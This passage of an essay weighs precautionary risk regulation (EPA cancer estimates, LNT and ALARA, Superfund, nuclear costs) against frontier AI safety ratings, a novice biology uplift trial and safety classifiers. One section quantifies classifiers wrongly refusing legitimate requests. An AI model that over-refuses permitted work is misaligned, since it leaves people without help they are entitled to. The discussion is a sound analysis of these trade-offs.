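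Evidence from an interested party also needs checking. In 1987 EPA cut its potency estimate for the solvent methylene chloride by a factor of 8.8, relying on a model from industry researchers, who had argued for a 144-fold cut. The model traced the chemical through the bodies of mice and humans using 46 biological quantities, and EPA entered a single best estimate for each. Two government scientists then ran the model a thousand times, using a plausible range for each quantity. They found a more than 5 percent chance that EPA should have raised its potency estimate.

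The current dispute over ALARA is partly about incentives too. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warned that without ALARA companies might spend less on shielding and other protection. Its director of nuclear power safety, Edwin Lyman, said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that ALARA, though imperfect, had reduced exposures to very low levels, and that removing it would eliminate the incentive to keep them there.

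The Union of Concerned Scientists' best point is that the NRC proposes to drop ALARA while keeping LNT. If every added dose adds risk, letting doses drift up towards the limit means accepting some additional cancers to save money. The group also calls LNT scientifically established and maintains that no level of exposure is safe, which goes beyond what the evidence at low doses can show. Its argument doesn't need so strong a claim, because even if LNT has only a fair chance of being right, the expected harm, p × L, can still exceed the cost of a cheap reduction in dose.

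### Fixing the assumption in advance

Defaults also limit the discretion of the people who apply them. *Default and Inference Options*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, compares an agency to any organisation whose senior officials delegate decisions to staff, who may unwittingly decide differently than the officials would. A default prevents this only if it is "hard", meaning that staff need strong evidence to depart from it.

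Finkel described what can happen when an agency stops assuming the worse possibility before evidence rules it out. In November 1987 EPA drafted a 17-fold cut in its estimate of the potency of dioxin, a toxic by-product of incineration and some chemical manufacturing. It justified the new figure as close to the middle of a range between the results of a linear model and a threshold model. In June 1988 it proposed the same cut, but now justified the figure as consistent with the estimates of three federal agencies. By the time Finkel wrote, a panel of EPA's scientific advisers was reportedly about to find no clear scientific basis for any reduction.

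He objected to averaging the linear and threshold models partly because a chemical either has a threshold or doesn't, and partly because averaging rewards anyone who can create doubt. If the linear model gives a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the threshold model gives zero, weighting them equally produces an official estimate of 1 in 200,000. Giving the threshold model three times the weight lowers the estimate to 1 in 400,000. A company can therefore reduce the official risk gradually by making the threshold model look more credible, without ever settling whether a threshold exists.

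This objection is in tension with the rule p × L > C, which also multiplies a harm by a probability, so people can dispute p. A regulator can partly reconcile them by applying the rule once, to choose the default for a whole class of hazards, and then demanding strong evidence for exceptions. The regulator will then make mistakes in some individual cases that careful weighing would have avoided.

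The case against bargaining supports LNT more than ALARA. LNT assigns the same risk to the same dose everywhere, but under ALARA each licensee and inspector must decide what is "reasonable" for a particular plant. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA had in practice forced companies into ever stricter measures, and that she would rather hold the industry to the numerical limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to a law telling motorists on a road with a 55 mph limit to drive as slowly as reasonably achievable.

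### People an average leaves out

A single estimate of risk usually describes a typical person. In 1989 Finkel cited his own preliminary study of lung and colorectal cancer, which suggested that about 5 percent of people might be 25 times as susceptible to carcinogens as the typical person, and 1 percent about 100 times. On those figures, an exposure that gives a typical person a risk of 1 in 100,000 would give one person in twenty a risk of at least 1 in 4,000. The mean risk across the population would be about 7 in 100,000, because the most susceptible people raise the average.

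Finkel thought that cautious assumptions elsewhere in an assessment might make up for ignoring differences in people's susceptibility, but they would do so only by luck, because a cautious reading of rat tumours has no particular connection with how much humans vary. In his later appendix, he wanted EPA to choose cautious theories where the science was uncertain. He did not explicitly ask for the same caution about human variation, in part because the public had been less clear about how far to protect the most susceptible people. Variation among people is therefore a better reason to identify and protect sensitive groups than to adopt a cautious default for everyone.

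### Precautionary ratings of AI models

Developers of frontier AI have begun to reason in the same way about individual models. Anthropic requires safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model could give such help. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor on test tasks related to such weapons, and that some outside testers had found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The company therefore "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, though it did rule out the need for the next, stricter level.

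The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened its security to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model. It expected the classifiers to add moderate computing costs and block some legitimate requests. If all this cost, say, $50 million, and a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, the safeguards would be worthwhile if they had more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing one. Anthropic published no such calculation, but low costs make such a precaution easy to defend.

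Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model is rated "High" for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 OpenAI gave this rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition and called the rating precautionary. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) thought that, despite the uncertainty, releasing the model without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers.

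OpenAI extended the approach to cyberattacks. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that the company's models had improved from 27 to 76 percent on a hacking exercise in about three months, and that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI still judged that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of that level. But in February 2026 it treated the next one, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High because it could not rule the possibility out, again without definitive evidence. Fortune (2026) soon quoted the chief executive, Sam Altman, calling GPT-5.3-Codex OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as though tests had established it.

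"Cannot rule out" is a demanding standard if a developer applies it strictly, because no tests can prove that a capability is absent. Both companies have nonetheless ruled levels out for some models, so they must at some point judge the remaining doubt small enough. They did not give a probability for that threshold when they announced these ratings, so outsiders cannot check whether a company uses the same threshold for a model it badly wants to release.

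### A laboratory trial with novices

The tests behind such ratings mostly measure what a model knows, which is only indirect evidence of whether a beginner could use its help in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT.) In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, had eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Of these, 76 were assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, helped to fund the trial.

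Participants had to work out for themselves how to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Pooling results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But both groups rated YouTube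 as more helpful than any single AI model.

Tests on a computer have shown larger effects than these. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to AI answered over 17 percent of biology questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for novices without it, and their odds of success were about four times as high. A developer that relies on written tests could therefore overestimate how much its model helps a beginner in the laboratory. The laboratory trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 the average novice improved by much less than a factor of four at a typical task.

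It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no important help. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Suppose a developer had previously seen a 20 percent chance that its model doubled a novice's odds and an 80 percent chance that it made no difference. A non-significant result was 64 percent likely in the first case and about 95 percent likely in the second, so the developer should now put the chance of a doubling at

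(0.2 × 0.64) / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

A fall from 20 percent to 14 percent would change a decision about safeguards only if the decision was already close. Small studies of low radiation doses are inconclusive for the same reason.

The trial also measured an average, whereas a precautionary rating should account for the few people who might do great harm. An attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, learn to question the models more skilfully or already have some training. But participants who used AI more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which is some reason to doubt that persistence alone would have made the models much more useful. The trial also left out obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The researchers cautioned that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, and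 more capable models have appeared since.

### Whether companies have withdrawn a rating

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might switch off the ASL-3 measures for Opus 4 if it found the model was below the threshold. It does not appear to have done so. Its public log of changes to its safety framework, which runs to 26 May 2026, lists no withdrawal, although the company could have announced one elsewhere. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High for biology in August 2025, in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent, and was still treating its recent models as High in February 2026.

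Developers have little reason to revisit a model's rating once a more capable model has replaced it. When Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, Opus 4 was nine months old and Anthropic had already assessed Claude Opus 4.6. That month Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross a separate threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

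## The case that conservative assumptions multiply costs for little safety

Regulatory reformers agree that agencies should keep regulating carcinogens and radiation, and should require a precaution whenever the expected harm it prevents, p × L, exceeds its cost, C. They object to the numbers agencies put into that formula. An agency that overstates the harm will order precautions that aren't worth their cost, and will have less money and attention for other dangers. The reformers want assessors to report their best estimate of each risk, and regulators to stop tightening a rule when the next reduction in risk isn't worth its cost.

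### When caution is uneven

Excessive caution about one risk can leave people less safe overall, as Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). Suppose two competing pesticides, A and B, have true risks of 2 and 1 in a million, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. The official figures will be 4 and 10 in a million. A regulator who trusts them will restrict B, and farmers will switch to A, the more dangerous one.

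Conservative assumptions distort the ranking of risks because they exaggerate some risks more than others. An agency that relies on the most sensitive species tested tends to report a higher risk for a chemical that researchers have tested on more species. Exaggeration also grows with uncertainty. In the debate over air bags, estimates of lives saved seemed far apart if they differed by a factor of two, whereas estimates for carcinogens routinely varied by a factor of 100 or more. Choosing the high estimate therefore favours action on poorly understood hazards over well-measured ones.

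Finkel, the main defender of conservative defaults, thought one of the two best arguments against them was that they make some risk estimates more conservative than others. For example, a rule might assume that the person most exposed to a waste site lives at its boundary. At some sites this is nearly true, and at others the nearest house is hundreds of yards away. A regulator comparing two risk estimates would not know if one had a 1 in 10 chance of being too low and the other a 1 in 1,000 chance.

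Nichols and Zeckhauser's main real example is less convincing than their hypothetical one. When EPA decided in 1985 to cut the lead in petrol, critics warned that refiners might add more benzene, a carcinogen. EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extending a straight line down from data on heavily exposed workers. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had documented near current exposures, and it left women out of its estimate of deaths from heart disease. These choices exaggerated benzene's risk relative to lead's, yet lead still looked far worse, with perhaps 5,000 deaths a year against fewer than four cancers from benzene at service stations, and EPA went ahead with the cut. Nichols and Zeckhauser called it an open question whether conservative assessments raise or lower risk overall.

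They proposed that regulators use the expected value, which is the average of the possible risks weighted by their probabilities. If scientists see a 90 percent chance that a chemical's risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is

0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 = 1.9 in 100,000

This is about a fifth of the cautious figure and almost twice the most likely one. A regulator who ignores the probabilities can choose the worse of two options. Suppose one chemical certainly carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, while another has a 95 percent chance of being harmless and a 5 percent chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. The second has an expected risk of 1 in 20,000, half that of the first, but a regulator who compares only worst cases would choose the first.

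The probabilities are hard to find. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that nobody can objectively judge the probabilities for the largest uncertainties, such as how to extrapolate from high doses to low ones. They proposed asking several experts for subjective estimates. That invites the bargaining over weights that Finkel feared, though it would at least happen openly.

### How cautious factors multiply

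An assessor usually calculates a risk by multiplying several factors, such as how much of a chemical escapes, how much of it people take in and how potent it is. If the assessor doubles each of five factors to be safe, the result is 32 times too high.

A more realistic example allows for uncertainty about each factor. Suppose three independent factors each have a median of 1 and about a two-thirds chance of lying between one third and 3 (a lognormal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of 3). A cautious assessor takes the 95th percentile of each factor, which is 3^1.645, or about 6.1. Multiplying the three gives about 226.

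But all three factors are unlikely to be high at once. An underestimate of one will often offset an overestimate of another, so the spread of the product grows with the square root of the number of factors. Its true 95th percentile is

3^(1.645 × √3) ≈ 23

The assessor wanted a 5 percent chance that the estimate would be too low, but 226 lies near the 99.8th percentile, so the chance is about 0.2 percent. Adding more factors widens the gap.

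| Number of factors | Product of the 95th percentiles | True 95th percentile | Mean | Chance that the true risk is higher than the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 5% |
| 2 | 37 | 13 | 3.3 | 1% |
| 3 | 226 | 23 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 8,400 | 57 | 20 | 0.01% |

*A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) also calls this effect "creeping safety". Some critics have exaggerated it by reasoning that if each of five factors has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. Finkel pointed out that this counts only the cases in which all five are too low, although one severe underestimate can outweigh four overestimates. For five factors like those in the table, the correct chance is about 1 in 8,500, so the combined estimate is still far more cautious than anyone intended.

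Finkel's other reply is that a few very high possible values can pull the mean far above the median. He considered the product of three factors, each of which could be a hundred times too high or too low (a geometric standard deviation of roughly 10). The true 95th percentile of the product is then about 700 times the median, and the mean is about 2,800 times the median. An estimate set at the 95th percentile has only a 5 percent chance of being too low, yet it is a quarter of the mean risk, so a regulator who used it would not be overcautious by the reformers' own standard of expected value.

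This is a good reason to use a correctly calculated 95th percentile, but not to multiply percentiles together, which in the same case gives about 86,000, or 30 times the mean.

### What researchers found at Superfund sites

Congress created the Superfund programme in 1980 to clean up hazardous waste. Viscusi and Hamilton's *Cleaning Up Superfund* (1996) put the average clean-up cost at $25.7 million per site. Several researchers examined whether inflated estimates caused some of this spending.

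Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that EPA's technical guidance told assessors to combine cautious assumptions in a way that produced much stricter clean-ups than the agency's own policy called for. Under that policy, no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people potentially exposed after a clean-up should face a cancer risk above EPA's goal. The criticism applies even if EPA was right to be cautious, because an agency that wants the 95th percentile should object to getting the 99.8th.

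Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, measured the effect of compounding in two ways. The first divides the multiplied estimate by the true value at the percentile the assessor aimed for, and the second finds the percentile at which the multiplied estimate falls. In the three-factor example, the ratio is about 10 and the percentile is about 99.8. Cullen applied both measures to simple products and five published simulations, and found that the compounding was dramatic in some cases and less notable in others.

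*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997), the largest of these studies, covered 141 sites. It replaced EPA's cautious figures with averages for the concentration of contaminants, how long people were exposed and how much they swallowed. EPA's estimates were 27 times as high as the recalculated ones. Setting each of the three factors at three times its average would be enough to produce that gap. With average figures, more than 40 percent of the sites where EPA required a clean-up would have moved into a range where clean-up was at its discretion.

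The researchers did not adjust EPA's estimates of the chemicals' potency. The total exaggeration could be greater if those estimates were also too high, or smaller if they were too low or if EPA overlooked a route of exposure. The result shows that many clean-ups depended on cautious exposure figures, but not that those clean-ups wasted money, which also depends on their cost and on how many people lived nearby.

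Poor choices also had causes other than conservatism, which better estimates would not have removed. Viscusi and Hamilton, in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied decisions at 130 sites and found that the level of risk regulators aimed for depended largely on political factors and common biases in judging risk.

### The price of the last increment

Regulators can also develop tunnel vision and keep trying to reduce one hazard after the cheap reductions are gone. Suppose the waste at a site would cause ten cancers, and each stage of a clean-up removes 90 percent of what remains but costs twice as much as the stage before.

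| Stage | Cost | Cancers prevented | Cost per cancer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $5 million | 9 | $0.6 million |
| Second | $10 million | 0.9 | $11 million |
| Third | $20 million | 0.09 | $222 million |

The whole project costs $35 million and prevents almost ten cancers, an average of about $3.5 million per cancer. If society is willing to pay $10 million to prevent a cancer, only the first stage is worth doing, even though the project's average cost is well below that limit. But if assessors overstate the number of cancers 27-fold, the third stage appears to cost about $8 million per cancer and so seems worth doing too.

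The way an agency counts risk also affects how many cancers its spending prevents. EPA concentrated on the risk to individuals at each site rather than on the number of people exposed. A review from the Independent Institute, a libertarian research group, compares two sites. Spending $200 million would probably prevent one cancer at the first and four at the second, where more people were exposed. The review adds that nobody lives within range of many Superfund sites, so some of the money may go to removing hazards that no one will encounter.

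*The Superfund Debate*, a critique in Issues in Science and Technology, replies that pollution from such sites often spreads slowly and reaches only a few people. If regulators count only total cancers, they may leave it in place unless "its victims are lucky enough to be many in number". This disagreement is about fairness, and a more accurate risk estimate would not settle it. A government may decide that nobody should have to live with a 1 in 100 risk from a neighbour's waste, even if protecting one household costs more than saving a life elsewhere. This argument does not support clean-ups where nobody lives or is likely to live.

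In a survey of risk regulation, Viscusi attributed an "inordinately high cost per life saved" partly to restrictive mandates that legislators write into the laws agencies must apply.

### Problems with best estimates

The reformers' remedy also has weaknesses. One is that "best estimate" is ambiguous. In one of Finkel's examples, a skewed distribution has a median of 10, a most likely value of 0.75 and a mean of 36.5. A scientist could honestly call any of these the best estimate. Only the mean reflects how large the errors might be, and it is the one Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted.

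Some best estimates are also unstable. Finkel compared two animal experiments that differed only by one tumour. At a certain low dose, the best-fitting curve put the risk at 1 in 1.7 million for the first experiment and 1 in 10,000 for the second. EPA's cautious method gave figures only 25 percent apart. Nichols and Zeckhauser acknowledged that best-fit curves could be this fragile, but answered that the cautious method merely conceals the scientists' ignorance. It does conceal how much the experiments left unknown, but an agency that had to choose one number would still be unwise to let it depend on a single tumour.

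Nor are all the usual assumptions cautious. Besides the neglect of differences in people's susceptibility, Finkel gave several examples:

- Standard models of how pollution spreads through air assumed simple terrain, and could underestimate exposure among hills or buildings.
- Assessors added the risks of separate substances together, though asbestos workers who smoked had more than three times the cancer rate that addition would predict.
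- Until shortly before he wrote, assessments typically covered only direct exposures such as drinking contaminated water, and missed the vapour people breathe in the shower.

At a smelter in Tacoma, EPA found that it had overestimated arsenic emissions from the main chimneys about fourfold and underestimated leaks near the ground about twofold. Because the leaks were closer to people, the two corrections roughly cancelled out. If EPA had corrected only the chimney figure, its estimate would have become less accurate. Removing only the assumptions that overstate risk could likewise make other estimates less accurate.

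Cost estimates need the same scrutiny as risk estimates. The plastics makers who predicted that the vinyl chloride limit would ruin them were badly wrong, and a regulator who had lowered the risk estimate but believed the industry's figures might have rejected a worthwhile rule. Suppose a filter would prevent $60 million of expected harm a year and costs $30 million. If its opponents claim that it costs $80 million and the regulator believes them, the regulator will wrongly reject it, even with an unbiased estimate of the harm.

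### What ALARA costs

The word "reasonably" in ALARA was supposed to let licensees turn down dose reductions that cost too much. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC argues that this test gradually gave way to an expectation that licensees would use any available method of cutting doses, however little it achieved. The agency attributes the change to the vagueness of "reasonably" combined with the threat of enforcement.

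A clear rule for when to stop reducing radiation doses requires a price on each unit of dose avoided. Regulators measure the total dose to a group in person-rem, so 1 rem to one person counts the same as a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people. At the nominal risk of 5 percent per sievert (100 rem), 1 person-rem implies 0.0005 deaths. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding 1 person-rem is worth $5,000.

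The linear no-threshold (LNT) model is compatible with a fixed price per unit of dose avoided, because it assumes that every unit of dose does the same harm. Reformers can therefore keep the model and still ask licensees to stop reducing doses when further reductions would cost more than that price.

The NRC reports that nuclear companies differ widely in what they will spend to reduce exposure and that their benchmarks generally "significantly exceed" the agency's own published dollar value for a person-rem. A plant that pays up to $30,000 per person-rem is spending up to $60 million per death prevented. The variation is also a concern, because $300,000 avoids 10 person-rem at $30,000 each and 60 at $5,000 each.

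However, companies may have staffing reasons to spend more. A worker who has already received a large dose may be unavailable for later jobs, and lower doses may make recruitment easier. Some spending that looks excessive for protecting health could therefore still be sensible.

Reformers expect looser rules to save a lot of money. The Idaho National Laboratory claimed in a 2025 report that such rules "could dramatically improve the cost-competitiveness of nuclear energy", as quoted in Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development*. But the NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry only about $9.53 million a year. State regulators would save about $244,000 and the NRC itself about $704,000.

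In *A Closer Look at NRC's Proposed Rule Eliminating ALARA* (2026), Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that these savings were "quite small" compared with annual operating costs. He added that workers might demand higher pay if their doses rose even slightly, which could cancel the savings. The harm from higher doses could also cancel them. At $5,000 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,900 person-rem a year across all licensees would do $9.53 million of damage.

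The NRC's figure has a narrow scope. Existing licensees would not have to change anything, and many will have paid for their shielding long ago. The Idaho laboratory also considered a bigger change, including a fivefold increase in the public dose limit. The NRC says it could not quantify every cost and benefit. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what ALARA has cost over fifty years, or how much it has raised the price of building new reactors.

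It does weaken the claim that ALARA is a heavy burden on today's licensees. If licensees are greatly overspending, either the total is modest or the NRC expects most of them not to change their practices. In its proposal, the agency refers to "great economic costs" and stifled innovation without quantifying them. Reformers who want every precaution to pass a numerical test should be reluctant to rely on a benefit nobody has estimated.

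### The running costs of AI safeguards

The same tests apply to the classifiers that AI developers use as safeguards, which cost computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate requests.

Good engineering can reduce the computing cost. Suppose a thorough classifier adds 25 percent to the cost of answering a request. A developer could instead run a simple filter that adds 1 percent, and send only the most suspicious 5 percent of requests to the thorough one. The average extra cost falls to

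1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%

The drawback is that the thorough classifier never checks anything the simple filter misses. A forecast of a safeguard's cost can therefore be too high if it assumes the design won't change, as industry forecasts for chemicals have sometimes been.

Wrong refusals can multiply much as cautious risk estimates do. If a request must pass three independent filters, and each blocks 1 percent of legitimate requests, together they block almost 3 percent. A low average refusal rate can also hide a high rate in one subject. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and wrongly refuses 100,000 of them, or 1 in 1,000. If all the wrong refusals are among the one million requests about biology, a tenth of those requests go unanswered, while almost nobody outside biology notices.

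Making a classifier stricter brings diminishing returns. Suppose ten of the day's requests are truly dangerous, and the classifier stops nine of them on average while making those 100,000 wrong refusals, or about 11,000 for each dangerous request stopped. A stricter setting stops 9.9 on average but wrongly refuses a million requests. Stopping the additional 0.9 therefore takes another 900,000 wrong refusals, or a million for each additional dangerous request stopped.

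A reformer would weigh the cost of those refusals against the harm they prevent. If each refusal wastes ten cents of someone's time, stopping one more dangerous request costs $100,000. The stricter setting is then worthwhile if each additional dangerous request it stops had more than a one in a million chance of leading to an attack that would do $100 billion of damage.

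## The argument that AI safety rules would repeat the overregulation of nuclear power

Some opponents of AI safety rules go further than the regulatory reformers. They believe that cautious regulation made nuclear power so expensive that the United States stopped building reactors, that people died from pollution from the fossil-fuel plants that ran instead, and that early rules for AI would cause a similar loss.

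### Who makes the argument

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in AI companies, published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In its energy section, which Bradley (2023) reprinted on a free-market energy blog, Andreessen recalled that President Nixon proposed in 1973 to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000. He blamed "bad ideas that effectively outlawed fission" for the failure to build them. He also listed the precautionary principle and "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress, and called impeding AI "a form of murder", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

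In a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024), the transcript of a public conversation, Andreessen said that the creation of the NRC had guaranteed that Nixon's thousand nuclear plants would never exist. Shortform's *#2501* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 episode of Joe Rogan's podcast, reports him complaining that the NRC had failed to approve a new reactor design for 40 years. That is wrong, since the agency certified several designs from the 1990s onwards, including one later built in Georgia. But the country never came close to having a thousand plants.

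Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the nuclear example to AI. His essay *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), written for the Technology Liberation Front, cites the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power and other technologies. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer said that Americans had "precautionary-principled" nuclear power out of existence, and he compared proposals to limit the computing power behind AI models to the rules he thinks ruined it.

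Thierer would accept precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". He differs most from defenders of conservative defaults in requiring that the harm be highly probable. Under the rule p × L > C, a 1 percent chance of a very large loss can justify a precaution, but Thierer's test would reject that precaution however large the loss.

Other writers object to how governments regulate nuclear power, as well as how strictly. An article in The Spectator Australia points out that no country needs a general electricity code, because building codes cover wiring and product rules cover toasters. But the United States gave nuclear energy its own agency in 1946. Andreessen likewise wants governments to regulate uses of AI, such as drug design, and leave the underlying technology alone. This approach works less well for a model that can help someone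 make a weapon, since no product regulator would see that use before the harm occurred. In the same conversation, Andreessen worried that licensing rules for doctors and the power of teachers' unions would keep AI out of medicine and education. If he is right, regulating uses could also hold back the technology.

### The steps from cautious rules to lost lives

Manufacturers usually get cheaper and faster with practice. Suppose each doubling of the number of reactors built cuts the cost of the next one by 10 percent. A country that goes from 100 reactors to 800 has doubled its total three times, so the cost falls to

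0.9³ ≈ 0.73

of its earlier level. If new rules raise costs enough to stop construction at 100, the country never gets that 27 percent reduction. It also loses experienced welders, engineers and suppliers, so the next reactor costs more than the last one did, even if the government later repeals the rules.

Meanwhile, utilities burn coal and gas to meet demand for electricity. The pollution kills people, but nobody can identify the victims, and their deaths get less attention than a reactor accident. A regulator who counts only the harm that a new technology might cause will miss the harm it would have prevented. Reason magazine takes this point from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that requiring proof of safety before anyone can try a technology leaves existing hazards in place. The magazine applies his argument to AI, which could speed up the development of medicines,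 diagnostic tests and self-driving cars.

The whole argument holds only if regulation caused most of the rise in nuclear costs, those costs ended reactor construction, and the reactors that were never built would have replaced a much deadlier source of power. AI must also resemble nuclear power closely enough for similar rules to have similar effects.

### What made American reactors expensive

The best evidence that American costs were avoidable comes from other countries. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, covers 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors built at the time. Costs rose rapidly in the United States but much more slowly in many of the other countries, and in some periods they fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus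 concluded that nuclear technology does not inherently become more expensive.

If something specific to the United States made its reactors costly, regulation is an obvious candidate. But the countries also differed in other ways. France, for example, had one state-owned utility that repeatedly ordered similar reactors, while dozens of American utilities ordered many different designs. A comparison of national costs cannot separate the effect of strict rules from that of building many different designs.

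The comparison is also evidence against blaming the linear no-threshold (LNT) model for rising American costs. Most countries follow the International Commission on Radiological Protection, so regulators in countries with stable costs also used the model and asked for doses to be kept as low as reasonably achievable. American regulators may have applied these ideas more strictly, but the ideas alone cannot explain why American costs rose so much faster.

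Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that the study chose its data selectively and ignored problems with the French figures. They also criticised its use of "overnight" costs, which are what a plant would cost if it were built in one night and accrued no interest. Leaving out interest makes it easier to compare engineering costs between countries, but it hides much of what delays add to the cost.

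For example, if the builder of a reactor with an overnight cost of $5 billion spends the money evenly and pays interest until the plant opens, the total cost is as follows.

| Construction time | Total at 5% interest | Total at 12% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 12 years | $6.8 billion | $10.6 billion |

Seven more years of construction add about $1.1 billion to the cost of a nuclear plant when interest rates are low, and higher rates add about as much when construction is quick. Together they add $5 billion, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. American builders faced both around 1980, when interest rates reached record levels. If a new safety rule caused the delay and the central bank raised the rates, it is impossible to calculate how much of the final cost is due to the rule, because most of the increase occurs only when the delay and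 the high rates coincide.

Regulators caused some delays. *Nuclear innovation in the age of AI* (2026), an opinion piece in the Lewistown Sentinel, gives the example of a 2009 requirement that containment buildings at new reactors in Georgia and South Carolina withstand a direct aircraft strike. It says the change came mid-construction, although the NRC did not license full construction at either site until 2012. The redesign still caused delay and expense, and the piece reasonably concludes that developers need stable rules. Meeting a strict requirement known from the start may cost less than meeting a mild one introduced halfway through construction.

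But the aircraft requirement had little to do with the radiation rules. Engineers strengthen a containment building to prevent a large release of radioactive material in an accident. ALARA mainly concerns the small doses that people receive while a plant runs normally, and the NRC expects only modest savings from dropping it. LNT can influence accident rules indirectly, because it increases the number of cancers that analysts expect if radiation escapes, but a regulator who believed that doses below some threshold cause no cancer would still want to prevent a meltdown. Opponents of AI rules who cite the price of American reactors are therefore citing costs that come mostly from accident prevention, design changes and delay, and only slightly from the assumption that low doses are harmful.

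### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American orders for new reactors had collapsed by 1975. Regulation was already growing by then, partly because of environmental lawsuits, so the timing is compatible with the overregulation argument. But the 1973 oil crisis had also ended decades of rapid growth in electricity demand. Utilities had ordered plants they expected to need in the 1980s, and when demand grew more slowly, they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Lenient rules would not have led utilities to build plants they didn't need.

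Later attempts to build reactors faced other difficulties. From about 2008, cheap shale gas made gas-fired plants attractive, since a company could build one in a few years and borrow much less. In Georgia and South Carolina, builders started before they had finished the detailed design and then had to redo some of the work. Their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017, and the South Carolina owners abandoned their two reactors. The Georgia owners finished theirs years late at more than twice the expected cost. Poor management and the loss of experienced suppliers explain much of this, though someone who blames regulation could reply that the suppliers disappeared because earlier rules had stopped construction.

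The Australian economist Quiggin (2023) answered Andreessen by comparing nuclear power with solar. New reactors worldwide had barely kept pace with closures, while companies were adding about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as the total capacity of all existing reactors. Comparing capacity overstates solar's contribution, because a gigawatt of panels produces perhaps a fifth as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of reactors. The steep fall in solar prices also came far too late to explain what happened to nuclear power in the 1970s. But reactors now have to compete with cheap solar power, so repealing safety rules is less likely to be enough to revive nuclear construction.

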